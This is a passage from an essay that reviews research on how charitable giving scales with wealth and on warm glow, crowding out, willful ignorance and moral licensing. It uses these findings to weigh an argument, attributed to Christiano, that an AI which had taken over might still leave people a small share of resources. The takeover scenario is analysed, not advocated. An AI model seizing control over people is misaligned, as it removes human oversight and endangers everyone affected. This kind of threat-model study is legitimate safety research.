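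Because the survey returned to the same households, Meer and Priday could also estimate how a household's giving changes as it gets richer. A household whose income rises from $60,000 to $70,000, or 17%, gives about 26% more. A household whose wealth rises from $150,000 to $200,000, or by a third, gives 9.8% more. Each estimate holds everything else constant, but people who prosper usually gain both income and wealth. Together, the estimates give no sign that the motive is close to satisfied at this level.

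European studies often find that the percentage of income people give falls as income rises. Schulz-Sandhof and Schupp report that high-income German households donate a smaller percentage of their disposable income than poorer ones. *Investigating the U-Shaped Charitable Giving Profile Using Register-Based Data* (2018), which links Danish donors to official records, finds a strong negative relationship between income and the percentage given. Its preferred explanation is a "standard of giving", a customary amount for each occasion. If everyone gives 100 kroner when a collector comes to the door, a surgeon gives a smaller percentage of income than a cleaner does. A person who gives by custom behaves like the founder with the logarithm, at least until the custom changes.

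The findings disagree partly because some count people who give nothing and others don't. Suppose half of the poorer households give 4% and the other half nothing, while all of the richer households give 2%. The average across all households is 2% in both groups, but among donors it falls from 4% to 2% as people get richer. The Danish result concerns only donors, and Meer and Priday find that the chance of giving anything at all rises with income, so both findings could hold in the same country. Results also depend on the choice of data, variables and statistical method. Different methods produce different curves even from the same 20,000 Austrian tax records.

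In 2015 Côté, House and Willer proposed that people with high incomes are less generous only where economic inequality is high. *No evidence that economic inequality moderates the effect of income on generosity* found no such effect in three large representative datasets, one of which covered 27,714 American households.

### The very rich

Surveys provide almost no information about giving by people with the highest incomes. Meer and Priday's data contain only two observations of households with incomes above $2 million a year, although such households supplied about 30% of all household donations in 2016. Tax returns suggest that the percentage of income given rises at these levels. Households that made between $2 million and $5 million gave an average of 3.44%, and those that made $10 million or more gave about 8.6%. Priday warns against reading much into these figures because the tax tables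 are much less detailed than the survey.

Income is also an odd baseline for a billionaire's giving. If most of her wealth is in unsold shares, their growth doesn't appear on her tax return, so she can give away a large percentage of her income but a tiny percentage of her wealth. The two measures differ for ordinary people too. A household that earns $100,000 a year, owns $500,000 and gives away 2% of its income is giving 0.4% of its wealth a year.

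Billionaires as a group don't look so different from that household. According to figures from the data firm Altrata, reported in *America's billionaires are worth $5.7 trillion* (Burleigh, 2025), 1,135 American billionaires publicly gave or pledged about $185 billion over a decade. That is 3.25% of their present wealth, or about 0.3% a year. The rate at the time was probably higher, since they owned less for most of the decade, but the $185 billion includes pledges they may not have fulfilled yet.

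*Forbes* magazine counts more strictly, leaving out pledges and money still held in a donor's own charitable fund. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the 25 biggest American donors have given away $275 billion in their lifetimes. That is 14% of their combined wealth, the lowest proportion since 2021. *Forbes* listed these 25 because they gave so much, so the 14% is weak evidence of how much rich people in general give.

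An earlier *Forbes* count, carried by Graphic Online, covers all of the 400 richest Americans, generous or not. They had given away $319 billion, or 4.6%, down from 5% a year before. In that year their wealth grew by $1.2 trillion to $6.6 trillion, a rise of about 22%, while their lifetime giving grew by $32 billion, or about 11%. Giving clearly lagged behind wealth, although a year is a short time to give away a gain that may have been unexpected. A lifetime total also includes decades of old gifts, so it would rise slowly even if people had started giving much faster.

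The share of wealth that billionaires give away varies widely. According to figures in ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) and IBTimes UK, George Soros has given away 76%, Warren Buffett 32%, Steve Ballmer 4.4%, Jeff Bezos 1.85%, Elon Musk 0.06% and Larry Page 0.03%. The percentages work out as lifetime giving divided by the sum of that giving and present wealth. Soros's share is about 2,500 times Page's. Of the 12 richest Americans, only Buffett has given more than a tenth.

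If the 400 had similar preferences and wealth alone determined how much they gave, their giving wouldn't look like this. Hardly any of them were close to the average of 4.6%, just as few of the students in Andreoni and Miller's classroom were close to the average there.

Some of the differences come from what each list counts. According to Independent Tribune's *Top 50 Donors*, the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*'s list of the 50 biggest donors of 2025 credits Bill Gates with the $3.7 billion he put into the Gates Foundation and Buffett with $1.3 billion given to four family foundations. *Forbes* counts money only once it reaches a working charity, which can take a long time because American law requires a private foundation to spend only 5% of its assets each year. A donor who puts $1 billion into a new foundation has therefore, after a year, given $1 billion by the first count and perhaps $50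 million by the second. For a question about motives, the first figure shows what she was willing to part with, though she may still control the money, while the second shows what other people have received.

Timing also makes it hard to compare giving with wealth. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018, but a $3.1 billion bequest from his estate put him among the largest donors of 2025. Someone who studied a similar person in middle age might have recorded a small share of wealth given, even if that person intended to give much more later. Bezos has promised billions for the climate and other causes, but Fortune (2026) puts the money he has verifiably paid out in the low billions.

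MacKenzie Scott's fortune came from her divorce from Bezos, and her case is close to a natural test of what a person does with sudden, vast wealth. Since the divorce, she has given away $26.4 billion, or 46% by *Forbes*'s measure, and parted with over three quarters of the Amazon shares she received. She is still worth nearly $37 billion because the remaining shares rose so much (Fortune, 2026). Cecilia Conrad, who runs the philanthropic organisation Lever for Change, told *Forbes* that people who didn't create their own fortunes often seem less attached to them. This makes sense if a founder also uses his shares to control the company. Giving them away would then set back his dominant goal as well as reduce his wealth, whereas Scott could give hers away without that setback.

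Musk is at the other end. His fortune passed $1 trillion in 2026, and he explains giving so little by saying that it is very hard to donate money in a way that truly helps people, as Fortune (2026) reports. This may not be the whole explanation, since Scott seems to manage it, but it does make it harder to infer preferences from the share of wealth people give. If the best opportunities are limited, a giver with a huge budget has to pay more for each further unit of good. That higher price could lower the share she gives, even if a bigger budget alone wouldn't have changed it.

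### Larger sums in the laboratory

An experimenter can decide who gets the larger sum, which removes the worry that rich and poor people differ in other ways, but even the larger sum is usually small.

Andreoni and Miller's classroom experiment contains a little evidence on this that is easy to miss. The students had between 40 and 100 tokens to divide, and each token was worth 10 to 40 cents to whoever held it. Andreoni and Miller mostly studied the price of giving. But every student also faced three pairs of decisions in which the price stayed the same and the budget grew:

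| Price of giving a dollar | Share passed from the smaller budget | Share passed from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (60 tokens, then 100) | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| $2 (60 tokens, then 75) | 21.2% | 20.7% |
| 50 cents (60 tokens, then 75) | 32.3% | 30.3% |

The share given fell slightly each time, even though the larger budget was worth only a few dollars more. One student split $6 evenly with the other person and then kept all of the $10.

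Andreoni and Miller also checked whether the students' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. If a student picks one split when another was affordable, they shouldn't later pick the second when the first would have left tokens to spare. Economists call a general form of this rule the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, and people who obey it choose as if they had a single, well-behaved formula like the founder's. Of the 176 students, 18 broke this rule or a closely related one, and only three did so by more than a trivial amount. Students who chose at random would have broken it about three quarters of the time. This suggests that the students gave consistently, including those who gave little.

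If students who fitted a textbook pattern only roughly are included, 47% were wholly or mainly selfish, 30% leaned towards equal payoffs and 22% leaned towards sending tokens wherever they were worth most. The mainly selfish group put a weight of about 0.24 on the other person, with an elasticity of about 2.6, so these students cared somewhat about others but cut their giving sharply when it became expensive.

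Fisman and colleagues could collect 50 choices from each student because they drew each budget as a line on a screen and let the student click on a split. More choices give a student more chances to contradict herself, so hardly anyone obeyed GARP perfectly. But 54 of the 76 came within 10% of perfect, whereas random choosers miss by 40% on average. In the 2007 published version, they added decisions about dividing money among three people, which show how a giver weighs two other people against each other as well as against herself.

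Neither experiment provides much evidence about wealth. The CES formula assumes that the share given doesn't depend on the budget. In the Berkeley experiment, neither the giver nor the recipient could get more than about $33 from a single decision, so a motive had hardly any chance to be satisfied.

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 18 comparisons from dictator games in which researchers deliberately varied how much real money people had to divide. People gave a smaller fraction when they had more to divide, with an effect size of 0.145 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). The effect is small, but the sums were small too. In the median comparison, the high stake was $20, which was 4.5 times the low one.

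The effect tended to be larger when the gap between the stakes was wider. The line that Larney and colleagues fitted to the 18 comparisons predicts an effect of about 0.44 for a hundredfold difference, though with so few comparisons the trend could be due to chance. The widest gap came from an experiment in Bangladesh, where some people divided a day's wages and others divided a hundred days' wages. In the usual version of the game, the effect was very large, at 1.10. In a version that let people take money from the other player, there was no such effect. Each version had only 45 participants, so it's hard to draw conclusions from either result.

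They found almost no effect of stakes in the *ultimatum game*, where the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. The proposer therefore has a selfish reason to be fair, which gets stronger as the sum grows. A dictator has no such reason, so it would make sense for stakes to affect the two games differently, although the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. An AI that had already taken over would be in the dictator's position, because no one could reject its offer.

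In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) offered students a chance to win a prize of up to €1,000, about a month's pay for a young person in Spain, and asked what fraction they would commit to a charity if they won. Students gave away 48% of a €5 prize, 26% of €100 and 22% of €1,000. Much of this fall came from a drop in the proportion who gave more than half, from 37% to 4%. About a tenth split the prize equally at every stake, and about a fifth gave nothing at both €5 and €1,000.

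As the prize rose 200-fold, from €5 to €1,000, the average gift rose 92-fold, from €2.40 to €220. Most of the shortfall occurred between €5 and €100. Between €100 and €1,000, a tenfold larger prize still brought an 8.4-fold larger gift. The €100 group took part online during the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. It is also easier to promise a fifth of a prize one will probably never receive than to give €200 from one's own account.

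In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors, with almost no conditions. On average they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Half had to share their spending decisions on Twitter and half kept them private. This made little difference to how generous they were, so they don't seem to have been giving for the sake of appearances.

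The 17% that went to charity is close to the share that players give away in many laboratory dictator games, which suggests that generosity with windfalls doesn't collapse as the sum rises from $10 to $10,000. But Big Think reports that the participants had answered an advertisement for a mystery experiment on the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, and people who follow TED may be unusually keen on good causes. They had also just received a large gift from strangers, which might make anyone want to pass some of it on.

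### People who become richer

Lotteries come closer to the relevant comparison because they make people much richer at random in their ordinary lives. In *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving*, Geys and Sørensen (2025) used Norwegian administrative records from 1993 to 2021 and found that small wins had no meaningful effect on giving. Wins above $10,000 made people more likely to donate for years afterwards and raised the amount they gave. Among those who donated, these wins also raised the percentage of annual income they gave.

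These winners could have given a stable share of what they saw as their income, rather than become more generous. Geys and Sørensen say the results fit people who treat a large win as a long-term addition to their income. For example, someone who earns $50,000 might give 1% of it, or $500. If she wins $500,000 and thinks of it as an extra $25,000 a year for 20 years, she gives 1% of $75,000, or $750. She is still giving 1% of what she counts as her income, but because her salary is still $50,000, her giving has risen on paper from 1% to 1.5%.

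Kotsadam and Somville (2024), in *Wealth and charitable giving*, offered winners and losers of a large housing lottery in Ethiopia a chance to give to charity. The winners had become much wealthier, but they were no more likely to donate. They gave slightly more money than the losers, but no more as a share of income and much less as a share of wealth. This may be partly because a flat is harder than cash to give away in small amounts, and a winner who moves into it might not feel any richer from month to month.

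How people got their money also affects how much they give. *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm* (2019) reports an experiment that randomly varied both people's earnings and their bonuses, and found that bonuses raised donations but earnings didn't. Lottery winners and dictator-game players are both spending money they didn't earn, so they may give more readily than someone who earned the same amount. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from them about the founder, or about an AI that acquired its resources by pursuing its dominant goal.

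Norwegians also give less when a tax makes them poorer. According to *Wealth Taxation and Charitable Giving*, a 1% tax on wealth reduces giving by 26%. A drop this large is plausible because a yearly tax of 1% takes a quarter of the return on savings that earn 4%, so people who base their giving on the income they expect from their wealth would cut it by about that much. This is another sign that giving responds strongly to resources, at least among people with enough wealth to pay the tax.

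### Which preferences fit

In the table of these comparisons, the last two columns would be equal if people gave a stable share, and the last column would always be 1 if they gave a fixed amount.

| Who | Resources multiplied by | Giving multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The same American students, with $6 and then $10 to divide | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Different Spanish students, with prizes of €5 and €1,000 | 200 | 92 |
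| American households when income rises from $60,000 to $70,000 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| American households when wealth rises from $150,000 to $200,000 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| The 400 richest Americans over one year (lifetime giving) | 1.22 | 1.11 |

A fixed amount fits badly in every row. The linear founder is also a poor description of people in general, since most people give something at ordinary prices. However, a large minority of students behave like her and give nothing.

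American households with incomes between about $10,000 and $400,000 give roughly the same share of their income on average, though individual households may not follow this pattern. In Germany and Denmark, the percentage seems to fall as incomes rise. In laboratory experiments, the share people give also falls as the sum available to them grows, but slowly. A mixture of motives would explain this. Someone might give a percentage of her income to her church and a customary amount to a door-to-door collector, and keep the customary amount the same when she gets a raise.

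No single formula describes how the very rich give. Soros, Buffett and Scott resemble the founder whose dominant goal is satiable, who keeps what she needs for it and gives away much of the rest. Page and Musk look more like the founder whose wish to help is satiable, or like one who barely has the wish. But these are guesses from one number per person. Someone with the same number might instead plan to leave everything to charity in a will, or might not have found anything worth funding.

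Between €5 and €1,000, the share that the Spanish students gave fell by about 29% for each tenfold increase in the prize. There is no justification for extending this trend much further, but if it continued while an agent's resources grew by a factor of a trillion, a share of 2% would fall to about 0.03%. That is still hundreds of millions of times more than the trillionth that Christiano asks for. If the agent instead gave a fixed $2,000, the share would fall by the full factor of a trillion. Christiano's argument can therefore survive giving that lags behind wealth, provided that giving keeps growing at something like this rate.

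The spread between individuals worries him more than the average trend. An AI that took over might be one agent, or a few similar ones, with no generous giver like Buffett to make up for one who gives as little as Page. Even Page's 0.03% is far above a trillionth, but it covers only his gifts so far, and what he would do with a thousand times as much wealth is unknown.

To settle whether giving keeps pace with wealth, a study would have to follow the same people from modest means to great wealth. Start-up employees would be a good group to study. Some own shares that become worth tens of millions of dollars when their company goes public, while employees of similar firms end up with shares worth nothing, largely through luck. A researcher with access to tax records could compare the two groups' giving, including bequests, from ten years before the public offering to 20 years after. She would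 need to record gifts to a person's own foundation separately from what the foundation pays out, and to measure giving against wealth as well as income.

Someone who gave $2,000 a year out of $100,000 and then has $5 million a year to spend might keep giving about $2,000, give about $100,000 (the same 2%), or give away half. Each would support a different formula. The researcher would have to report how many people did each, since an average of $100,000 could come from a few people giving millions. She would also want to ask what they thought more money could achieve, because their giving might level off if they had run out of causes they trusted, even though they still wanted to help.

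## Whether people want to help or to have helped

Suppose the founder feels guilty in any year when she hasn't given away 2% of her income. Her giving grows with her wealth, as Christiano's argument requires. But the children may get little from it, because writing the cheque relieves her guilt whether the charity spends the money well or badly. An AI with a similar motive could keep setting aside a share of its resources for people without ever checking whether they were better off.

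The same $2,000 could come from someone who wants the children to get well and would be upset to learn that her money had achieved nothing. Because the two donations are identical on paper, economists have looked for situations in which the two givers would behave differently, such as when somebody else pays first or when there is an easy way to avoid giving.

### A model with two reasons to give

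Economists call the satisfaction of having given *warm glow*. James Andreoni, who later ran the classroom token experiment with Miller, built it into a formal model in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). Earlier models assumed that donors were *pure altruists*, who care how much good gets done in total but not who pays for it. Andreoni's *impure altruist* cares about the total and also, separately, about how much she gave herself. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give*, use this version:

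U = (1 − α − β)·ln(x) + α·ln(T) + β·ln(d)

Here *x* is what the donor keeps, *T* is the total the cause receives from everyone, and *d* is her own donation. The weight α measures how much she cares about the good done, and β measures how much she cares about having given. A pure altruist has β = 0, while someone who gives only for the warm glow has α = 0.

If nobody else supports the cause, *T* and *d* are equal, so a founder with $100,000 whose two weights add up to 0.02 gives $2,000, however the 0.02 is divided. The two motives lead to different gifts if the government taxes her $500 and hands the money to the children's charity. If she is a pure altruist, she cuts her own gift to $1,500, because the children still get $2,000 and she has as much left as before. If she gives only for the warm glow, paying the tax provides none, so she gives 2% of her remaining $99,500, or $1,990. If the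 two weights are equal, she gives about $1,775.

Economists call the cut in her gift *crowding out*, and they call it complete when the cut equals the tax. For a pure altruist, crowding out is complete unless the tax is more than she would have given without it.

She also cuts back when other people give of their own accord. With α = 0.02 and β = 0, the founder wants the total to be 2% of her income and the others' gifts combined, so once others have given about $2,040 she stops. Nearly every real charity receives far more than that. Andreoni points out that in a large enough population, the pure model predicts that almost nobody will contribute, which is a poor description of the American Red Cross. Warm glow explains why people give anyway. (An altruist for whom the thousandth child mattered as much as the first would also keep giving, so the argument depends on concern tapering off as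 the total grows.)

### When somebody else gives first

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Bolton and Katok gave some dictators $18 and their recipients $2, and other dictators $15 and their recipients $5. If only the final amounts matter, someone who would give $4 in the first case should give $1 in the second. On average, gifts fell by about $2.20 instead of $3, so the extra money given to recipients crowded out 74% of its value in gifts. Andreoni had found 72% crowding out in 1993, but Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated his experiment and found complete crowding out. Another team found either none or complete crowding out, depending on how they presented the tax.

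Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that the 74% doesn't measure how much of the motive is altruism, because donors with different motives can show the same crowding out. Suppose a donor has $40, others have given $10, and crowding out is 80%. These figures fit a donor with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10, but also one with α = β = 0.35. They even fit a donor with no altruism who always gives away 80% of what she has, since taxing her a dollar lowers her gift by 80 cents.

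Measuring crowding out at two different totals avoids this problem. When the cause has received little, an extra dollar does a lot of good, and altruism is the donor's main motive. As the total rises, further help matters less to her, but the warm glow from her own gift remains. An impure altruist should therefore respond less to other people's gifts as those gifts grow.

To test this, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum, between $4 and $34, to buy the child books. Each student had $40 or $46 and could add any part of it. The students knew that nobody else would buy books for that child. On average they gave $20.82, about half of what they had.

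Crowding out was 97%, statistically indistinguishable from complete, when the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 at the student's expense, and 82% when it rose from $28 to $34. The evidence for a decline is not very strong (p = 0.07), but it is stronger (p = 0.013) in the cases where the foundation gave more and the student lost nothing. In those cases, each extra dollar from the foundation lowered the student's gift by 64 cents at the low level and 42 cents at the high one. If warm glow had been the students' only motive, these gifts wouldn't have changed.

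The model that best fits the whole group puts a weight of 0.594 on the books the child receives and 0.021 on having given, so warm glow makes up only about 3% of the students' generosity. Fitted one by one, 37 students were pure altruists, 33 had both motives and eight gave only for the warm glow. (The other seven nearly always gave everything or nothing, so their motives couldn't be separated.)

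This is the best evidence that people want to help rather than merely to have helped, but the set-up was unusually favourable to altruism because each student was the only person who could do more for one particular child. The same estimates imply that once others had given more than about $62, a student with $40 would have no reason to give more except warm glow. Most charities received more than that long ago, so a person who cares mainly about results could give to them mainly for the glow.

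*Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis by De Wit and Bekkers, found that an extra dollar of government support is associated with 64 cents less in private donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in other kinds of data. Warm glow could explain why crowding out nearly disappears outside the laboratory, but there are other possible explanations. Most donors have little idea how much the government gives, and they can't respond to a grant they have never heard of. A grant might also persuade people that a charity is worth supporting.

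Even where private donations fall after a charity gets a government grant, donors may not be the cause. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations* reports that in studies that find larger drops, the whole drop seems to come from charities doing less fundraising. It also describes a study of 5,000 British charities that applied for lottery grants, in which winning one didn't reduce a charity's other income. In the United States, people gave 8% less to education when state lotteries began to fund it, partly because some states heavily advertised that funding. Field data therefore can't settle how much ordinary donors care about results.

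### When dictators can also take

People may also give because refusing would look bad, to others or to themselves. One way to test for this is to offer them a respectable way not to give.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) describes an experiment with students at the University of Maryland. Each student received $5, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share with another student. In the first group, 17 of 24 dictators gave something. Dictators in a second group could also take $1 from the other student, and those in a third group could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third, but everyone had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

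The CES formula assumes that a dictator cares only about how much money each person ends up with. If so, a dictator who would give $1 when she could keep everything should still give $1 when she could also take money, because her favourite option is still available. Most of List's students didn't behave like this. With the chance to take up to $5, only five of 50 gave anything, and at least half took $4.50 or more.

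Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues repeated the comparison online in *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (2012), with adults from across Denmark who shared 300 kroner (about $50). The proportion of dictators who gave fell from 74% to 34%, and it fell almost as far when both people had done the same work for the money. Nicholas Bardsley had found a similar pattern in a 2008 study. All three studies support the re-analysis of Engel's survey over the original.

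The last two columns of this table come from the averages that List and Cappelen and colleagues report. The recipient began with a third of the money in every case.

| Dictators | Gave something | Recipient's final share | Average amount the dictator gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who could only give | 71% | 42% | $1.33 |
| Students who could take up to $1 | 35% | 36% | $1.33 |
| Students who could take up to $5 | 10% | 17% | $2.52 |
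| The same, with earned money | 6% | 27% | $4.00 |
| Danish adults who could only give | 74% | 43% | 29 kroner |
| Danish adults who could take everything | 34% | 26% | 79 kroner |

List suggests that the available options change what counts as decent behaviour. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but it looks quite restrained when they can also take $5. On this reading, many gifts in ordinary dictator games come from a wish not to be as selfish as possible, which a small gift is enough to satisfy.

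But the last column shows that people still made sacrifices. Measured against the most selfish choice available, students who could take up to $5 gave up nearly twice as much as those who could only give. When the money was earned, students gave up three times as much, because two thirds of them neither gave nor took anything. People's reluctance to take what belonged to someone else held up fairly well in these experiments, even though their wish to be generous was fragile.

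This matters for the argument about AI because an AI that had taken over could take whatever it liked. Christiano's minimum requires it only to leave people what they need to live on, which is closer to not taking than to giving. The results for students who hadn't earned their money are less encouraging, since they left the other person a sixth of the total on average, and many left almost nothing.

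### When people can avoid knowing

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave people a different excuse. In their design, as Grossman and Hua (2025) describe it in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a dictator chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. In one version, the recipient gets $1 under A and $5 under B, so the dictator can give the recipient $4 more by giving up $1. In the other version, the recipient's amounts are swapped, so A is better for both. The dictator doesn't know which version she is playing, but she can find out for free by clicking a button.

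Anyone who cared about the other person's payoff would click to see it. In the original experiment, 44% chose without looking. Grossman and Hua combined 14 later studies and found nearly the same rate, 45% of 3,332 people, although it ranged from 16% to 73% between studies. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result when not even the experimenters could link people to their choices, which makes it unlikely that people were only protecting their reputation.

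In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), the largest analysis, Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% chose not to learn how their decision would affect the other person. When people could avoid this information, the proportion who behaved altruistically was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone could see the consequences. Vu and colleagues think people avoid it partly to keep a good opinion of themselves. A person who never learns that option A costs somebody $4 can take the $6 and still think of herself as fair.

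Some of this ignorance may just be inattention. Grossman and Hua report that it drops sharply when people have to choose actively whether to look, and drops further when the information appears unless they decline it. But laziness doesn't easily explain why people readily click the button when ignorance wouldn't give them an excuse to be selfish. A few people seem to avoid the information to commit themselves to the generous option, since they might be tempted to be selfish if they knew that being generous did no good. Studies in Norway and some studies with donations to charity found no effect of the excuse.

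The experiments show that concern for others is often too weak to make people seek out facts that would oblige them to act on it. Most people did look, though, so the experiments don't show that this concern is a pretence.

### When people can avoid being asked

Saying no to a fundraiser in person is unpleasant, and some people may give just to avoid it. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested this by sending fundraisers to 7,668 households around Chicago to collect for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity in another state. Some households had no warning. Others got a flyer on the door the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers included a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed.

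If a flyer tells people when a fundraiser will call, we'd expect those who enjoy giving to stay home and those who give under pressure to go out. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. With a plain flyer, 9% fewer did, and with a flyer that had an opt-out box, 23% fewer did, counting households that ticked the box as not opening. The plain flyer didn't reduce the number of gifts. With the box, the proportion of households that gave fell by 28% from 7% for the hospital, and by 40% from 5% for the other charity.

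Nearly all the missing gifts were of $10 or less. Larger gifts became slightly more common, though the increase could be chance. Only one household posted a cheque or gave online instead, and more would have done so if people had simply disliked talking to strangers on the doorstep.

DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model to these results and to separate experiments in which they paid people to answer a survey at the door. They estimate that 75% of households felt neither altruism nor warm glow towards the two charities, and that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. Saying no to the hospital's fundraiser felt as bad as losing about $3.75. By this estimate, each visit for the hospital left the household worse off by $1.10 on average and raised only 24 cents after costs. The 75% figure doesn't mean that those households care about nobody, since many of them probably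 gave to causes of their own choosing. DellaVigna and colleagues warn that the motives for those gifts may be quite different.

In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman studied Salvation Army bell-ringers at a supermarket before Christmas. They put ringers at one or both of the two main entrances. Some stayed silent and others said "please give" to people passing. Across more than 17,000 passings over four days, asking raised donations by 75%. But when shoppers could use another entrance, an estimated 26% to 33% of them avoided a ringer who spoke. Hardly any avoided a silent one, and hardly anyone went out of their way to find a ringer.

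Social pressure could also explain this, but Andreoni and colleagues think it more likely that shoppers use the other door because they know that being asked will make them feel for those in need and want to give. If that is right, the shoppers' concern was real but depended on someone prompting it, much as shard theory predicts. A motive like this could be strong at the moment of being asked and still lead to very little giving over a year, because the person who has it also controls how often anything triggers it.

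### Whether donors care how much good they do

William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans in the early 1990s how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this weak response to quantity *scope neglect*. In later surveys, people have often offered more to achieve more, but seldom in proportion. The payments in the bird study were hypothetical, and each person saw only one number, so they had little to help them judge whether 20,000 birds was a lot.

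The warm-glow explanation is that people were buying the feeling of having done something for birds, which costs about $80 however many birds are involved. But giving a steady amount to charity doesn't alone show that someone is indifferent to results. The founder with Cobb-Douglas preferences gives $2,000 whether a dollar helps one child or ten, even if she gives only for the children's sake. Her choice between charities is a better test. If two charities do the same work for the same children and one achieves ten times as much per dollar, anyone who cares about the children should choose that one.

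Donors often don't give to the charities that help most. Caviola, Schubert and Greene's 2021 review, *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, traces this partly to donors' preferences, since many favor causes close to their hearts, and partly to false beliefs. In an earlier study by Caviola and colleagues, ordinary Americans guessed that the best charities helping the global poor were about 1.5 times as effective as the average one. Experts estimated that they were about 100 times as effective. Someone who believes the first number has little reason to compare charities. When Caviola and colleagues told participants how large the difference was, the participants gave more to the most effective charity, so ignorance explained at least some of the apparent indifference.

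Donors also differ from one another. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood (2017) replaced part of the emotional story in a charity's fundraising letters with scientific evidence that a programme worked. This made no difference on average, but people who had given large amounts before gave more and people who had given small amounts gave less. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment who sent tokens wherever they were worth most were also responding to results. IZA World of Labor describes American evidence that when giving becomes more expensive, donors cut back most on charities that seem to have plenty of other money. We would expect this if donors cared whether their gifts were needed.

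### How much of a gift is for the recipient

No single percentage fits all of these results, but about half is a reasonable guess for small gifts that people make when somebody asks. When households could tick a box to avoid the fundraiser, between 60% and 72% of the usual number still gave, but some of those will have given for the warm glow. At the supermarket, about 43% of the money given when ringers asked wouldn't have been given if they had stayed silent. When dictators could take as well as give, the number who gave fell by between half and six sevenths. The proportion is probably higher for larger gifts, since larger gifts on the doorstep didn't fall when households could opt out, and for the students buying books it was nearly everything.

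Halving a 2% share to allow for this would hardly affect Christiano's argument, which requires only a trillionth. How an agent uses the share matters more. Suppose the founder gives only for the warm glow, and the clinic that gets her $2,000 has stopped treating anyone without telling her. She gets the same satisfaction as before, so she has no reason to check on the clinic. If an epidemic doubled the number of sick children, she would still send $2,000. An AI of this kind might be satisfied once it had set aside a region for people, and have no motive to check whether their crops had failed. In Soares's examples, by contrast, the AI wants the wrong thing for people.

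Very few people in these experiments were motivated only by warm glow, and a mixed motive leads to much better choices. Suppose 99% of the founder's motive for helping is the wish to have given and 1% is concern for the children. She gets the same warm glow from any $2,000 gift, so it can't affect her choice between a good clinic and a useless one. Her concern for the children is then enough to make her choose the good one, provided she knows which it is and has nothing else to gain from the other.

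A weak motive settles a choice much less reliably when finding out what would help takes effort. Finding the better clinic might take her an afternoon, and 1% of a weak motive may not be worth an afternoon to her. Many dictators wouldn't even click a button to find out. An AI with the same mix of motives would probably treat people well where their needs were obvious or where they could tell it what was wrong, and neglect them where it had to find out for itself. How much that would matter depends on how much effort the AI needs to get information, which might be far less than a busy founder needs.

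## Whether one good act weakens the next

Someone who gives partly for the warm glow may feel that she has done enough. Suppose the founder sends $500 to the children's charity in March, then turns down a similar appeal in April because she still feels generous. Psychologists call this *moral licensing*, which means behaving less well because of an earlier good act. The opposite pattern is *moral consistency*, in which one good act makes another more likely. The March gift might lead the founder to see herself as someone who supports sick children, and so to give again in April.

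### Credits, credentials and consistency

One of the two main psychological explanations for licensing is *moral credits*, which *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares to money in the bank. Good acts add to the balance and bad ones reduce it. The person still sees the bad act as bad, but feels that earlier good acts offset it. An early version of the theory holds that people have a level at which they feel comfortably moral, and that they make less effort once a good deed lifts them above it. It also predicts that people who fall below that level will do something good to get back up, which psychologists call *moral cleansing*.

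*Moral credentials* change what a later act seems to mean. In one early observation, restaurants with a dress code were more likely to turn away a badly dressed Black couple if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason. After refusing the white couple, the staff could be confident that refusing the Black couple would look fair. Credentials should therefore work best when the later act is ambiguous.

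If credits are real, the motive to help can be satisfied. The founder would give until she felt good enough about herself and then stop, however rich she was. Credentials needn't reduce her giving, but they could affect how she treats children in the rest of her life. After a large gift to the clinic, she might approve an app that keeps children up at night and not think it uncaring. Consistency would sustain or increase her giving.

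How much either pattern changes her giving depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an appeal arrives every month and she says yes to one in five. If she never said yes twice in a row, she would still say yes to one in six, because a weak motive seldom produces two gifts in a row anyway. But if each gift excused her for a year, she would give only once every 17 months on average, because she would refuse for 12 months and then take the usual five to give again. Consistency can have a larger effect even if it lasts only until the next appeal. If she said yes 60% of the time after a gift and 20% of the time otherwise, she would say yes to one appeal in three.

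### The first experiments

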